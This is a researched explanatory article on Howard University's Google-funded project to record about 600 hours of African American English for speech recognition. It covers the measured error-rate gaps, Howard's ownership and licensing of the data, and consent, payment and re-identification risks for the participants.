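# Gloria Washington on community ownership, consent and trust in Black speech data

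## Gloria Washington and the Howard project to record Black speech

Gloria Washington is an associate professor of computer science at Howard University, a historically Black university (HBCU) in Washington, DC. She helps lead Project Elevate Black Voices, a partnership with Google that recorded about 600 hours of African American English (AAE). The recordings are meant to improve automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns speech into text in voice assistants, dictation and captions. Howard owns the recordings, and Google, which paid for the work, may use them under licence.

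Washington worked in industry before joining Howard around 2015. Howard University's *The GenAI Revolution, Ep 2* (2024), a podcast episode in which she discusses the project, links the move to the lack of Black computer scientists she had seen in industry. She now runs the Affective Biometrics Lab, and her profile on Howard University's events site lists her fields as human-centred computing, affective computing (the study of technology and emotion) and biometrics. On the podcast she described human-centred AI as work that brings psychology, sociology and ethnography into building AI systems, along with "a regular person" who steps back and wonders what could go wrong. She has said little publicly about the speech project, and much of the detail comes from colleagues, especially Lucretia Williams, the project lead at Howard.

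### Why natural AAE is scarce in training data

AAE covers the varieties of English that people speak in many Black American communities, with their own grammar, sounds and vocabulary. Some writers call it African American Vernacular English, Black English or Ebonics. Speakers can leave out the verb "be", as in "he a pastor". *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists several sound features, including "test" without its last consonant, "this" with an initial d, "with" ending in f, and "pin" and "pen" pronounced the same. Speakers use these features to very different degrees, and many switch in and out of them during a day.

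An ASR system learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and it does best on the kinds of speech most common in its training data. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes the higher error rates for AAE speakers mainly to training data in which most of the speech is Standard American English and a disproportionate share of the speakers are white.

The companies have not fixed this, even though millions of Black customers talk to their products. Courtney Heldreth, who leads a user-experience team for responsible AI at Google, explained why in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (2023). Heldreth wrote that Black users shift away from AAE when they address a device, because they have learned that it will otherwise misrecognize their speech. This is code-switching, changing one's way of speaking to suit the listener. As a result, the company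 receives little natural AAE, and a system trained on this audio gives users no reason to stop code-switching. Google's privacy rules also limit what data its engineers can use.

Google had also tried dialect classifiers, programs that pick out likely AAE from a large pool of recordings, but Heldreth judged the yield insufficient. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), published in the same month as Heldreth's post, describes a classifier-based approach that cut the gap in error rates between AAE and mainstream American English by about 38.5%, leaving more than half of the gap in place.

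People also code-switch when talking to other people, so existing research archives are less useful than their size suggests. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection, holds more than 220 interviews. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) used only the 48 in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. It excluded the rest because speakers may shift toward standard forms with a stranger or an interviewer who is not African American.

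In a demonstration on the Howard podcast, Sabrina Bramwell, a graduate student who worked on the project, asked Apple's Siri how far she was from "the crib", meaning home, and got no help. When she said "home" instead, she got an answer, though an odd one. She then asked for directions to the crib, and Siri offered a place called Soul Food Crib. The exchange illustrates code-switching well but faulty speech recognition less well, since Siri seems to have recognized the word but not its meaning. More recordings would help with mishearing but would not by themselves teach an assistant that "crib" can mean home.

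### How large the gap in error rates is

As an example of the harm, Washington said on the podcast that the voice assistants in BMW and Ford vehicles do not understand Black people, and that the distraction could cause a wreck. Williams has pointed to emergency calls made by voice. Neither offered measurements, but other researchers have them.

The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct human transcript. In the best-known comparison, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They cut recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds, then matched 2,141 snippets from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender, for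 a total of 19.8 hours of audio. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and it was highest for Black men, at 41%. Microsoft had the best system (27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers) and Apple the worst (45% and 23%). These averages understate the practical difference, because a transcript with half its words wrong is useless, and error rates reached at least 50% on 23% of the Black speakers' snippets but only 1.6% of the white speakers'.

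Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the part of the software that caused the gap. Speech recognisers of that period combined an acoustic model, which handles sounds, with a language model, which estimates which word is likely to come next. Vocabulary could not explain the gap, since the systems' lexicons already contained 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. Grammar did not explain it either. The researchers could not inspect the companies' language models, so they used public ones such as GPT-2 as stand-ins. These predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better on average, although they gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor". The gap was also just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which left the acoustic models as the remaining explanation. This matters for the Howard project because it means that more text would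 not have fixed the problem, but more recorded speech might.

The Black speakers lived in North Carolina, upstate New York and the District of Columbia, and all the white speakers lived in California, so region and race vary together. But region is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because errors also rose with the density of AAE features. The researchers counted these features in a sample of 150 snippets and found the fewest in Rochester, New York, where the median error rate was 20%, close to the two Californian sites at 18% and 15%. In Princeville, North Carolina, where the features were about four times as dense, the median error rate was 38%.

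All of this evidence concerns outdated software. The article by Scott and colleagues was published more recently, but they ran their tests in 2022, on word lists read by four speakers from each ethnic group. They found mean error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers, and no difference for IBM's system. Four speakers per group are too few to establish how large the gap is.

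*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) provides a better recent measurement. It tested nine freely downloadable models on Fair-Speech, a Meta collection of about 26,000 recordings by US speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.45% of Black speakers' words wrong, against 2.79% for white speakers. That threefold gap is wider than the twofold one of 2020, although the model makes few errors with anyone. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had nearly equal error rates, 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for white speakers, but Qwen still transcribed Black speakers more accurately.

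These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2020, because everyone in Fair-Speech read the same prompted sentences, whereas Koenecke and colleagues used conversation, which is harder to transcribe. Reading from a prompt also removes AAE grammar and vocabulary, so the test covers only pronunciation, and probably careful pronunciation. The gap in ordinary AAE conversation may well be larger. Ginjala and colleagues also did not test the commercial assistants on people's phones and in their cars.

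### From the first talks to the release of June 2025

The project began as a conversation between Washington and Heldreth. In *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users*, an August 2025 article in Howard's student newspaper, The Hilltop, Washington dated the start to "almost five years ago", which would be late 2020, and credited Heldreth with first identifying the problem. Washingtonian, a city magazine, credited the idea to both of them. Heldreth had been studying users' experiences with speech recognition. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) reported that recognition failures psychologically harmed African American users, who came away feeling "othered". In Heldreth's later account of the first talks with Washington, the two asked why AAE speakers should have to code-switch for a device at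 all.

Google and Howard announced the partnership on 20 September 2023. Google would supply money, recording infrastructure and user research. Howard would recruit the speakers, coordinate with other HBCUs, manage the outside vendors and keep the repository. In the announcement, Heldreth named Washington as principal investigator and quoted her hope that the project would grow into "a whole consortium of HBCUs". Heldreth also introduced David Green, a Howard English professor who would identify features of Black speech and help transcribers with them.

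Williams ran much of the work that followed. Jazette Johnson, then a senior research scientist at Howard, was on the core team in the first year, according to Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The team found speakers through eight community events around the country, then asked each volunteer to record answers to ten questions a day for three weeks, according to Howard University's *Howard Researcher Lucretia Williams and Industry Partners Explore Artificial Intelligence's Bias*. Many of the questions were informal and about Black life, so that people would answer as they normally talk. Green gave the example of speaking for a minute or so about a favourite home-cooked dish. A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings.

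In September 2024 Washington said on the podcast that the team had 600 hours, from places including Atlanta, Baltimore and the District of Columbia, and still planned to visit Houston, Alabama and New Orleans. The figure was still 600 hours at the release nine months later. It is not clear from the public accounts why. She may have been giving the target, or the later trips may have added little that passed checking.

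Howard and Google released the collection in June 2025 as the Howard African American English Dataset 1.0. It covers 32 states, according to Howard University's announcement, and includes more than 530 speakers, according to Washingtonian. That averages a little over an hour of speech per speaker, or about 20 seconds per answer if everyone had answered every question. The announcement lists Washington and Heldreth as co-principal investigators, one for each institution, and Williams as project lead. Flannery also named Washington and Williams among the leaders in *AI and HU*, an article in Howard's alumni magazine that autumn.

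Howard's 600 hours is a large collection of AAE but a small speech dataset by industry standards. It is about thirty times the audio that Koenecke and colleagues used for their test, while OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours. A dataset of this size is therefore better suited to adjusting or testing an existing recogniser than to building one from nothing. Wav2Vec2-large, an older model among the nine that Ginjala and colleagues ran, had its final training on 960 hours of read English.

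The team knows its coverage is uneven. "We didn't get everything," Washington told The Hilltop. The paper reported plans for a consortium to gather more recordings, including from states with small Black populations such as Arizona. Williams has spoken of adding other dialects of the African diaspora spoken in the United States. Washington thinks some of the project's lessons would also apply to African dialects and to people who learned English as a second language.

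### Tests with the recordings

On the podcast in 2024, Washington described a test to establish a baseline, in which the team would play samples from its recordings to Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant and measure how well they performed. Her message to the companies was "this is how bad your systems are". Neither she nor Howard's announcement of the release gave any numbers, and neither Howard nor Google appears to have published the results since. The institute's one paper on the project, which Johnson presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in Yokohama, is about lessons from collecting the data, judging by its title.

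In 2024 Washington expected Google to use the recordings to improve Google Assistant, and by August 2025 Google was the only user of the dataset, according to The Hilltop. She also mentioned research at Howard on telling real voices from faked ones. In October 2026 Hill (2026), in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices*, still described the improvement of speech recognition as under way. No one seems to have published a comparison of one recogniser's error rates on unfamiliar AAE speakers when trained without the Howard recordings and then with them. Until someone does, the case that the dataset improves recognition rests on general evidence about training data and acoustic models, which is good but does not show how much of the gap 600 hours can close.

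## Why Howard owns the recordings and what that lets it control

Google paid for the recordings, but Howard owns them. Washington defends this by arguing that an owner from within the community will protect the data, and she wants a group of HBCUs to look after it eventually. She has made this case in short interview answers, so some of the reasoning has to be inferred.

### The case for a Black-led owner

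In October 2023 Ayesha Rascoe, the presenter of NPR's *With new research, your smart speaker might better understand African American English*, told Washington that voices are biometric data and that people in marginalised communities may not want to hand them over. Washington replied that Howard had drawn up guidelines at the start, mainly to stop companies tracing or harming the speakers. She said that Google had agreed to them and that other companies would have to follow them too. Eventually, she said, there would be "a consortium of HBCUs that protect and celebrate it".

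A month earlier, in Google's announcement, she had cited Howard's history of making Black people "feel comfortable being themselves" as a reason for choosing it. Heldreth added that outside vendors had handled earlier collections from underrepresented groups and did not always know the culture. This is a good argument for having Howard collect the recordings, since people who trust the collector are less likely to code-switch. But it does not settle who should own them, because Google could have paid Howard to find the speakers and then kept the recordings.

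The argument for ownership concerns what happens to the recordings after they are made. Howard decides which companies get access to them. Washington came closest to making this argument in her interview with The Hilltop, when she said "Our data is controlled" and that any company that gets access has to understand the need to protect the community.

The strongest argument for Howard's ownership is roughly that recordings last for decades, and nobody can foresee everything a company will want to do with them. If Google owned them, the speakers would depend on the future policies of a firm with many other interests. Howard depends on the goodwill of Black students and families, and of the churches and other HBCUs that helped collect the recordings. A careless release would hurt it badly, and as owner it can refuse to release them. A consortium would guard against Howard changing its policies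 or running short of money.

Washington has stated the conclusion and the power to refuse, but the points about Howard's incentives and the consortium as a check on Howard are inferences. She did not explain in these interviews why a university would protect people better than a company bound by a strict contract.

She was defending one arrangement for one dataset, and did not claim that every community's data should belong to an institution of its own. She came closest to a general principle in a January 2024 interview about AI ethics with the jobs news outlet WorkingNation, when she asked "why can't we have community advocates, the moms and the fathers" in the discussion. That is a claim about who should take part in decisions, and it is a harder standard to meet than ownership by a university. Howard is a Black-led institution, but the more than 530 people in the recordings do not own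 them, and there is no public account of those people having a vote on licences. A consortium made up only of universities would not include the mothers and fathers either.

Williams makes a broader claim than Washington about who holds such data. In a book chapter quoted in Howard University's *A Tool for All*, she wrote that powerful institutions' possession of Black people's data "historically has never ended well". She still favours collecting it, because she expects new technology to exclude Black people otherwise. Her argument supports strong safeguards, whoever owns the data.

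### What Howard owns and what Google may do

Under the arrangement described in Heldreth's September 2023 post, Howard controls the licensing and serves as steward, deciding who may use the data, and on what terms, on behalf of the people it came from. In return for its money and technical help, Google obtained a licence to use the data commercially, which does not give it ownership. Washington told The Hilltop that Howard keeps the recordings on campus servers.

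Howard had few established models to follow. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, found some community-driven collection projects but judged that participatory governance, in which a community helps make decisions about its data, was underdeveloped. It also noted unresolved concerns about ownership and consent on platforms that crowdsource speech from paid workers or volunteers.

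Howard owns these recordings but not the dialect, so a company it turns away can record its own speakers, as Meta did for Fair-Speech, or use a public collection. Howard's bargaining power therefore depends on having something hard to get elsewhere, in this case 600 hours of relatively natural speech transcribed by people who know the dialect.

Neither Howard nor Google appears to have published the licence. The public descriptions do not say how long it lasts, whether it covers later versions of the dataset, or whether Google may use the voices to build synthetic speech as well as to recognise speech. Synthetic speech is a realistic prospect, because Washington told NPR that her longer-term goal was an assistant that could code-switch and speak AAE to its user, which would require an artificial voice. A speaker who is happy to help a phone understand Black callers might be much less happy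 to help create an artificial Black voice.

### Who can get the data, and in what order

Howard's plans for access seem to have narrowed as the release approached. In 2023 Heldreth wrote that Howard would be able to share the dataset with those looking to improve speech technology. In the spring of 2025, a Howard University article about a campus symposium said the dataset would be "publicly available" within the month. Howard released it in June, but only to researchers and institutions at HBCUs. Howard does not seem to have explained the difference, and the spring article may have used the phrase loosely.

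Researchers at HBCUs have to apply for access to the recordings for a specific project, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025). *Speech recognition programs don’t get everything right, especially if you’re Black*, from the local radio station WTOP, lists chatbots and model evaluation as possible uses.

Howard has given two kinds of reason for owning the recordings, one about protecting participants and the other about who benefits from the data. According to Washingtonian, the university keeps ownership so that nobody misuses the data in ways that compromise privacy or harm participants. In its June announcement, Howard said it wanted uses that reflect the needs of communities whose speech has often been excluded or misrepresented by computer systems. Williams told WTOP that HBCUs should have the data first for their own research,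 and that "we" should not be "left behind" as the technology improves.

The second reason, giving HBCU researchers a head start, better justifies restricting access to HBCUs. Howard could protect speakers by vetting each project, since a careful linguist at a state university poses no greater risk to them than one at an HBCU. But a head start is useful only if other researchers have to wait. HBCU researchers could use it well by adapting a free recogniser to AAE or by running the before-and-after comparison that nobody seems to have published.

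Everyone outside the HBCU network has to wait for Howard to consider wider access. Howard intends to prioritise work that fits the values of "inclusivity, empowerment, and community-driven research". Almost any applicant could claim these values, so access will depend largely on who judges the claim, and Howard's announcement did not name a committee or a procedure. Companies have to negotiate with Howard. Washington told The Hilltop in August 2025 that Howard was discussing guidelines on the use of the data with "large companies", which she did not name, and was exploring further licences.

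That autumn, Flannery described the dataset as "currently open to researchers at HBCUs". Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which Washington directs, also says on its website that HBCU teams have first access. As of late 2026, Howard does not appear to have announced a second commercial licence or a date for opening the data to other universities.

The consortium also seems to be at the planning stage. In Howard University's *Howard’s Human-Centered AI Institute Bridges Disciplines to Make AI Work for Humans*, published in late 2025, Washington described it as future work on how best to preserve, safeguard and use the recordings. She said HBCUs that had already worked with the team were excited about using the dataset and "developing these fair usage guidelines". So some of the rules were apparently still being written several months after the release,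 whatever Google had agreed to in 2023.

In November 2026, Howard University announced a pilot with AXM Technologies to work out how an archive can decide which AI uses of its historical newspapers to permit, and keep a reliable record of those decisions. The pilot does not involve the speech recordings or give anyone the right to train a model. But a steward of speech data needs the same kind of record, so a system that works for newspapers might later be used for speech recordings.

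### Google's position

In practice, "HBCUs first" means that HBCUs have priority over other universities and Google's competitors, but not over Google. Google had been promised a commercial licence since the 2023 announcement, and was still the only user that The Hilltop reported in August 2025. This probably means the only company, or the only user outside Howard, since Howard's own research on faked voices also uses the recordings. Two months is a short time to expect results from other HBCUs, which had to apply and find staff, while Google had been preparing for years. Still, no public account seems to name a project at another HBCU that has used the data.

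This leaves out some of the people the project is meant to help. As long as Apple, Amazon and the carmakers whose assistants Washington criticised have no licence, their Black customers gain nothing from the recordings. Google has an advantage that comes partly from its funding and partly from Howard's caution.

Google's licence is also the most likely way for the project to do much good soon. For Black users to stop having to code-switch for their devices, a company that makes devices has to use the data, and no HBCU sells a voice assistant to millions of people. If Howard kept the recordings entirely to itself, it would protect the speakers but wouldn't improve anyone's phone. The objection is therefore more to how little the public can learn about the licence's terms than to Google's use of the data.

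Google may also have influenced the rules. Washington told NPR that "we" created the guidelines and Google agreed to them. Heldreth wrote that Google's AI Principles, the company's published commitments on AI, "directly inspired" Howard's best practices. Both accounts can be true if Howard wrote its rules with Google's principles in mind. But rules based on a company's existing commitments are unlikely to require much that the company hadn't already accepted.

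Howard's control is hardest to enforce after a company has trained a speech recogniser on the recordings. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to bring its transcripts closer to the correct ones. The trained model then runs without the recordings, so if Howard ended a licence and the company deleted every audio file, the model would work exactly as before. The dependable way to remove the recordings' influence is to go back to a version that never used them and train again, which is expensive. Howard would also struggle to detect a breach, because a product's transcripts do not show which recordings were used to train it.

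Some harmful uses would not involve the recordings. A recogniser that understands AAE could help drivers get directions, but it could also help police monitor calls. The Hilltop also cites 2024 work by Sharese King, a linguist at the University of Chicago, and colleagues, who found that AI models often linked AAE speakers with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and assigned them less prestigious jobs. A better recogniser could make this worse in some settings by accurately transcribing someone's dialect for a language model that then rates them lower because of it. A licence could forbid the company that signs it from such uses, but would be hard to enforce against that company's customers.

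Howard's public statements do not describe a remedy. In the spring of 2025 Williams spoke of "creating and enforcing" fair use guidelines, but the report of her talk does not explain how enforcement would work. Howard could presumably sue for breach of contract or end the licence. It might also be able to inspect Google's use or make Google withdraw a model, but that depends on terms that are not public.

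### What Howard can still refuse

Washington's answer to doubts about control, as far as it can be pieced together from The Hilltop, is that the recordings are on campus servers, Howard chooses who gets them, and income from licences could pay for more safeguards.

Storing the data on campus reduces the risk that an outsider copies it, and Howard does not have to rely on a company to keep it. Google may still have a copy, because it supplied infrastructure for the collection and a company would normally bring audio onto its own machines to train a model. Washington, who raised the environmental harm that data centres have done in Memphis, also assured the paper that the project was not tied to AI data centres. That may be true of Howard's storage, but Google presumably trains its models in data centres, as other large developers do.

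Howard's choice of licensees is a stronger reply. Before it shares any files with a new company, Howard can demand audits, limits on use and penalties, and it can refuse a licence if the company won't agree. It has less leverage over Google, whose licence was part of the original agreement. Howard may be able to negotiate again, though, because it called the release version 1.0 and plans to collect more speech. Google will need Howard's permission to use later versions unless its present licence already covers them.

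Licence income could make Howard less dependent on Google's money and so freer to refuse Google's requests, but it would also give Howard a reason to approve applicants it might otherwise turn down. Gloria Washington's Howard University faculty profile lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the funders of her research, and all three make speech recognition software. There is no sign that this funding has affected any decision, and she has publicly criticised Google's and Amazon's assistants. Still, it is a good reason to give licensing decisions to people whose research does not depend on the applicants. A consortium could make those decisions, provided that its members did not all depend on the same few companies for grants.

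When The Hilltop interviewed Chase Howard, a first-year political science student, he asked how students could press the organisations involved to deliver "something tangible for students", and how Howard students could get internships and a place in the rooms where companies make decisions. More accurate software alone would not satisfy him. Washington had told NPR that she hoped her students would feel empowered to build their own tools with the recordings. Giving HBCUs first access helps with that, but it does not get students hired at Google. The university could ask for paid internships or joint research posts as a condition of future licences, and a company would find those much harder to fake than a commitment to inclusivity.

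## Mistrust, consent and payment in collecting the recordings

The project team expected many Black Americans to hesitate before letting researchers record their voices. *Centering Black Voices*, the 2025 case study that Washington wrote with colleagues for the CHI conference, cites the Tuskegee syphilis study as part of the history behind that hesitation. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, without telling them what they had, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. The case study also cites *Medical Apartheid*, Harriet Washington's 2006 history of medical experiments on Black Americans.

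Others around the project have also described the problem. Amy Quarkume, who directs Howard's master's programme in data science, said on Howard University's 2024 podcast that research in Black communities is "just not the cleanest story". Besides medicine, she criticised the models that banks, Amazon and Uber apply to Black people, which she said "have not been based on us". Speaking about universities in a September 2025 talk to journalists, Williams said institutions often "go to communities and extract, and then they never hear from them again" (National Press Foundation, *Davar Ardalan and Lucretia Williams Transcript*, 2025). Darryl Wright, a member of Heldreth's team at Google, gave a milder warning in Heldreth's 2023 post, against entering an underserved community "without understanding their challenges with the technology". He did not mention past abuse.

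### Whether mistrust keeps people out

Heldreth's post cited concerns about trust as a reason technology companies have struggled to collect representative speech. This is plausible, although research on medical studies suggests that distrust is less closely linked to refusal to take part than one might expect.

In 2002 the physician Giselle Corbie-Smith and colleagues reported that 42% of Black respondents to a national survey, compared with 23% of white respondents, did not trust their doctors to explain research participation fully. Black respondents were still more distrustful after the researchers adjusted for social class. But when the bioethicist David Wendler and colleagues pooled 20 health studies in 2006, covering more than 70,000 people's decisions, they found almost no difference in consent. About 82% of invited African Americans agreed to take part, compared with 84% of non-Hispanic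 white people. Wendler's team concluded that researchers should focus less on changing minority attitudes and more on whom they invite.

Both findings can be true, since a person may distrust research in general and still agree to a particular request. Wendler's figures also leave out anyone the researchers never reached, and distrustful people may be harder to reach. The figures also come from health research, where a participant may hope for better treatment, while someone who gives a company an hour of speech can hope for little more than a better voice assistant.

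Williams's position is closer to Wendler's than to the idea that Black people refuse to take part. She told the journalists that she found hesitancy, whereas outsiders assume marginalised communities won't participate. Her remedy was to have "someone in the room who relates to them", and she recalled an older church group in New York that was "kind of excited" by the project. Howard has not released figures for how many people attended its events, signed up and finished, so nobody outside the team can calculate a consent rate. Even a high rate would be hard to attribute to trust alone, because the project also paid well.

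There is less evidence about trust in AI specifically. The Brookings podcast *Measuring Black women's trust in AI* (2025) introduced preliminary research on how Black women perceive AI. It started from the premise that wide adoption requires trust, including from groups that past innovations have harmed. But deciding to use a product is different from deciding to contribute a voice to it, and many people use assistants that they would not volunteer to train.

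Trust probably matters more for how people speak than for whether they sign up. Green, the English professor on the team, said of AAE in Heldreth's post: "It's not something people always want to share, at least not consciously." A wary participant can complete every task in careful standard English and collect the payment, but provide almost none of the speech that recognisers lack. The team therefore had good reason to work on trust even if it could have recruited enough people without it.

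### From a local event to three weeks of recording

Collection began in the summer of 2023, before Google and Howard announced the partnership, according to The Hilltop's *Google and Howard pair up to tackle racial disparities* (2023). About 200 people had joined by that October. Washington said participants answered short phone surveys by sending back a voice recording. The questions included what they would call a bowl of shrimp and grits and how they would finish the sentence "I wish a person ____". She and her colleagues were also visiting other HBCUs, including Spelman and Morehouse, to interest people in the study.

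Williams said the team travelled to community events in New York, Washington, Atlanta, New Orleans, Chicago, and northern and southern California. At each event, according to Howard University's release announcement, Black panelists who lived and worked in the area led a discussion of Black culture, technology and the spread of AI. Generative AI was then new to most people, and Williams said that older attendees especially were worried about it, including about whether strangers would start calling them. She wanted people to be able to "ask those uncomfortable questions regarding data privacy".

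The team introduced the recording study only at the end, and explained who would own the data, where it would go and where Howard would store it. This gave people a chance to raise objections before anyone asked them for anything. The setting was not neutral, though, because the panels also covered the importance of Black participation in innovation, which is close to an argument for signing up.

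Some participants probably never attended an event. The Hilltop published a link to an online sign-up form in October 2023, and the finished dataset covers far more states than the events reached. For anyone who joined online, the written consent form and any messages from the team had to take the place of the panel.

Participants then received ten questions a day by email for three weeks. Williams's examples included what they would do with lottery winnings, which dish they would bring to Thanksgiving or a family cookout, and what their mothers used to say to them when they were growing up. The team kept the questions light to avoid stirring up painful memories. Green explained on the podcast that a question about dinner can also bring out regional speech that a scripted sentence would not, because references to foods, restaurants and family customs differ from place to place, even between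 Washington and Baltimore.

Participants were talking to a device, a situation in which Black users have learned to code-switch, and no friend or interviewer was there to draw them back into ordinary speech. Informal questions should help, but it is hard to tell how much. Counting AAE features in a sample of the recordings, as Koenecke and colleagues did with theirs, would show how far participants relaxed.

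### What participants agreed to

Howard's announcements and the team's interviews describe conversations about privacy but not the terms of consent. They do not give the wording of the consent form or say whether it mentioned Google's commercial licence or how long Howard may keep the recordings. They also do not mention a right to withdraw.

Participants probably had a right to stop recording. US federal rules for research on people, which many universities also apply to privately funded studies, require consent forms to say that participation is voluntary and that a person may leave at any time. But the rules do not generally require researchers to delete the recordings a person has already made. For a speech dataset, a right to deletion matters more than a right to stop, because the recording takes three weeks and the data may be used for decades. A right to deletion would also need a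 deadline or a warning, since deleting a file does not change a model that a company has already trained on it.

A right to deletion would also complicate the protection of privacy. To remove one person's recordings, Howard would need a list linking names to files, and that list would be the project's most dangerous document if it leaked. Destroying the list would protect the speakers from a leak but leave Howard no easy way to honour later deletion requests. Howard must have had names and contact details at some point, because it paid participants and wrote newsletters for them.

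The newsletters count in the project's favour. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* found that few of the studies it reviewed included community feedback or validation after training a model. Participants can learn from a newsletter about a new licence or an unexpected use in time to object, although it does not give them a vote.

People also consented before the team had finished the rules for using the data. In September 2024, more than a year after recording began, Washington told the podcast that she and her colleagues were "going to do" guidelines on fair usage, and these were still unfinished when the dataset came out. Someone who recorded in 2023 could have learned who would own the data and what Google had promised, but not the final rules for everyone else, so they had to trust Howard to write good ones. That was reasonable to ask, provided that the form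 made it clear.

### The payment

Each participant who completed the three weeks received $599, according to Williams. Washingtonian reported "up to $599", which suggests that people who did less may have received part of that amount. If all of the roughly 530 speakers had received the full amount, payments would have totaled about $317,000.

Williams said the team wanted to pay as much as it could and chose $599 as the highest amount "before it can be taxed". This is a common misunderstanding, since recipients can owe income tax on smaller sums. At the time, $600 was generally the threshold at which an organisation had to report such a payment to the tax authorities. The team therefore based the figure on a reporting rule, not on an estimate of what the recordings were worth.

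The payment was still generous by industry standards. Moss (2026), in *HBCU Students & Alumni*, advertised a study by DataForce, a commercial data collector, that offered African American or African speakers $50 for recording short prompts at home for about an hour. Howard's participants were asked 210 questions. Their hourly rate would have fallen to DataForce's level only if they had spent about three and a half minutes on each question, or 12 hours in total. The recordings average about 20 seconds per question, so most participants probably earned more per hour than DataForce offered, although they had to take part for 21 days.

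Howard University's article on Williams's book chapter calls payment "extremely rare in an era of unchecked data access". This is fair to say of companies that copy text and audio from the web, but less fair to firms that commission recordings, as the DataForce advertisement shows. Howard stood out for how much it paid and for the discussions it held beforehand.

Payment can pressure people to consent as well as reward them for taking part. Williams argued that people take part when they feel researchers value their time, and a low fee would have repeated the extraction she criticised. But $599 is a large sum for a student, and one who needs it may skim the section on future uses. If most of the payment depended on finishing, a participant who had doubts in the second week would still have had a strong reason to continue. Weekly instalments would reduce that pressure without reducing the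 total.

Davar Ardalan, who spoke alongside Williams and wrote for the same book, said that payments were sometimes delayed because the university had trouble getting cheques to the right person. Late payments do more harm in this project than they would elsewhere, because it was designed to show that researchers keep their word.

The recordings can earn licence income repeatedly, but no public account describes the speakers receiving a share of it. So far they have been paid once, for their time. Williams told the journalists that the team was still thinking about how funding should work when a community owns something.

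### The promise not to look for speakers

Howard's guidelines were the project's main protection. Washington told NPR in October 2023 that the guidelines barred Google from trying to "find" the speakers, and that other companies using the dataset could not "further marginalize" them.

A rule against identifying participants is necessary because deleting their names does not make them anonymous. A voice reflects the size and shape of the speaker's throat and mouth, along with habits of rhythm and pronunciation. Speaker-recognition software converts a recording into a list of numbers, often called a voiceprint, and two recordings of the same person produce similar lists. Someone could try to identify a participant by comparing a voiceprint from the dataset with voiceprints from podcasts or online videos whose speakers are known, and looking for the closest match. The software can often work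 with a few seconds of clear speech, and the average Howard participant supplied more than an hour.

The answers themselves could also identify a speaker. A single remark about a mother's sayings would not, but 210 answers from one person may mention a church, a home town, a job and a family recipe. If the files are labeled with the speaker's state, the search becomes narrower still, since 530 people across 32 states average about 17 per state. Howard could disguise the voices electronically, but heavy disguise could damage the pronunciation that the project set out to record.

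DataForce's advertisement excluded residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington state. It did not include a reason, but the likely reason is that all three states have laws on biometric identifiers that cover voiceprints. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint and lets individuals sue. An ordinary recording is not itself a voiceprint, so the law does not automatically apply to a speech study. Still, Howard held an event in Chicago, and a consent form that met the Illinois standard would have been a sensible precaution everywhere.

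The ban on Google matters because the company has the technology to match speakers by voice. Its assistant has long had an optional feature that tells members of a household apart, and Google has voice samples tied to the accounts of customers who turned it on. There is no sign that it has tried to match those samples with Howard's recordings. With a clear prohibition, its engineers know not to try, and Howard has grounds for complaint if they do.

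However, a promise binds only those who make it, so it would not restrain a thief who copied the files. A company may also have to comply with a court order despite its promise, and an engineer might recognise a cousin's voice by accident. The speakers' protection from these risks depends on how few people hold copies and how well they guard them. The online sign-up page was a Google form, so at least some participants' details passed through Google's servers, although this does not mean that its speech researchers could see them.

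The rule for other companies is weaker, at least as Washington summarised it, because "further marginalize" has no plain meaning, unlike "find". A company could use the recordings to build software that detects AAE and sends callers who speak it to a cheaper, worse service. Most people would regard this as marginalisation, but the company could reply that it had done nothing to the 530 people in the dataset. Presumably the written guidelines also forbid other companies from tracing speakers, though Washington's answer mentioned this only for Google. The guidelines would work better with a list of banned uses, including identifying speakers, cloning their voices and sorting customers by dialect.

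These protections are also stronger if Howard's contract states them. In October 2023 Heldreth told The Hilltop that she wanted to ensure nobody could use the information against the community, and The Hilltop reported that Google and Howard were working together on the rules for access. Howard's practices also drew on Google's AI Principles, which Google rewrote in February 2025, dropping an earlier pledge not to pursue surveillance technology that violates international norms. If the contract relies on those principles instead of spelling out the ban on tracing speakers, the speakers lost some protection without anyone asking them.

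### Research on faked voices

The research Washington described to The Hilltop concerns audio deepfakes, which are artificial speech that imitates a real person. It suits her background in biometrics and addresses a gap in the field. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that studies of detectors rarely measure whether errors fall evenly across demographic groups. They usually give overall accuracy or the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where a detector wrongly flags real speech as often as it misses fakes), and either figure can look good even when most of the errors affect one group.

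The fairness studies it describes concern gender. One found that detectors were more accurate on female voices in several configurations, and another that they flagged real male speech as fake more often than real female speech. Detectors trained mostly on standard English might make the same kind of mistake with AAE. A bank that used one on its phone line could then lock out genuine Black customers.

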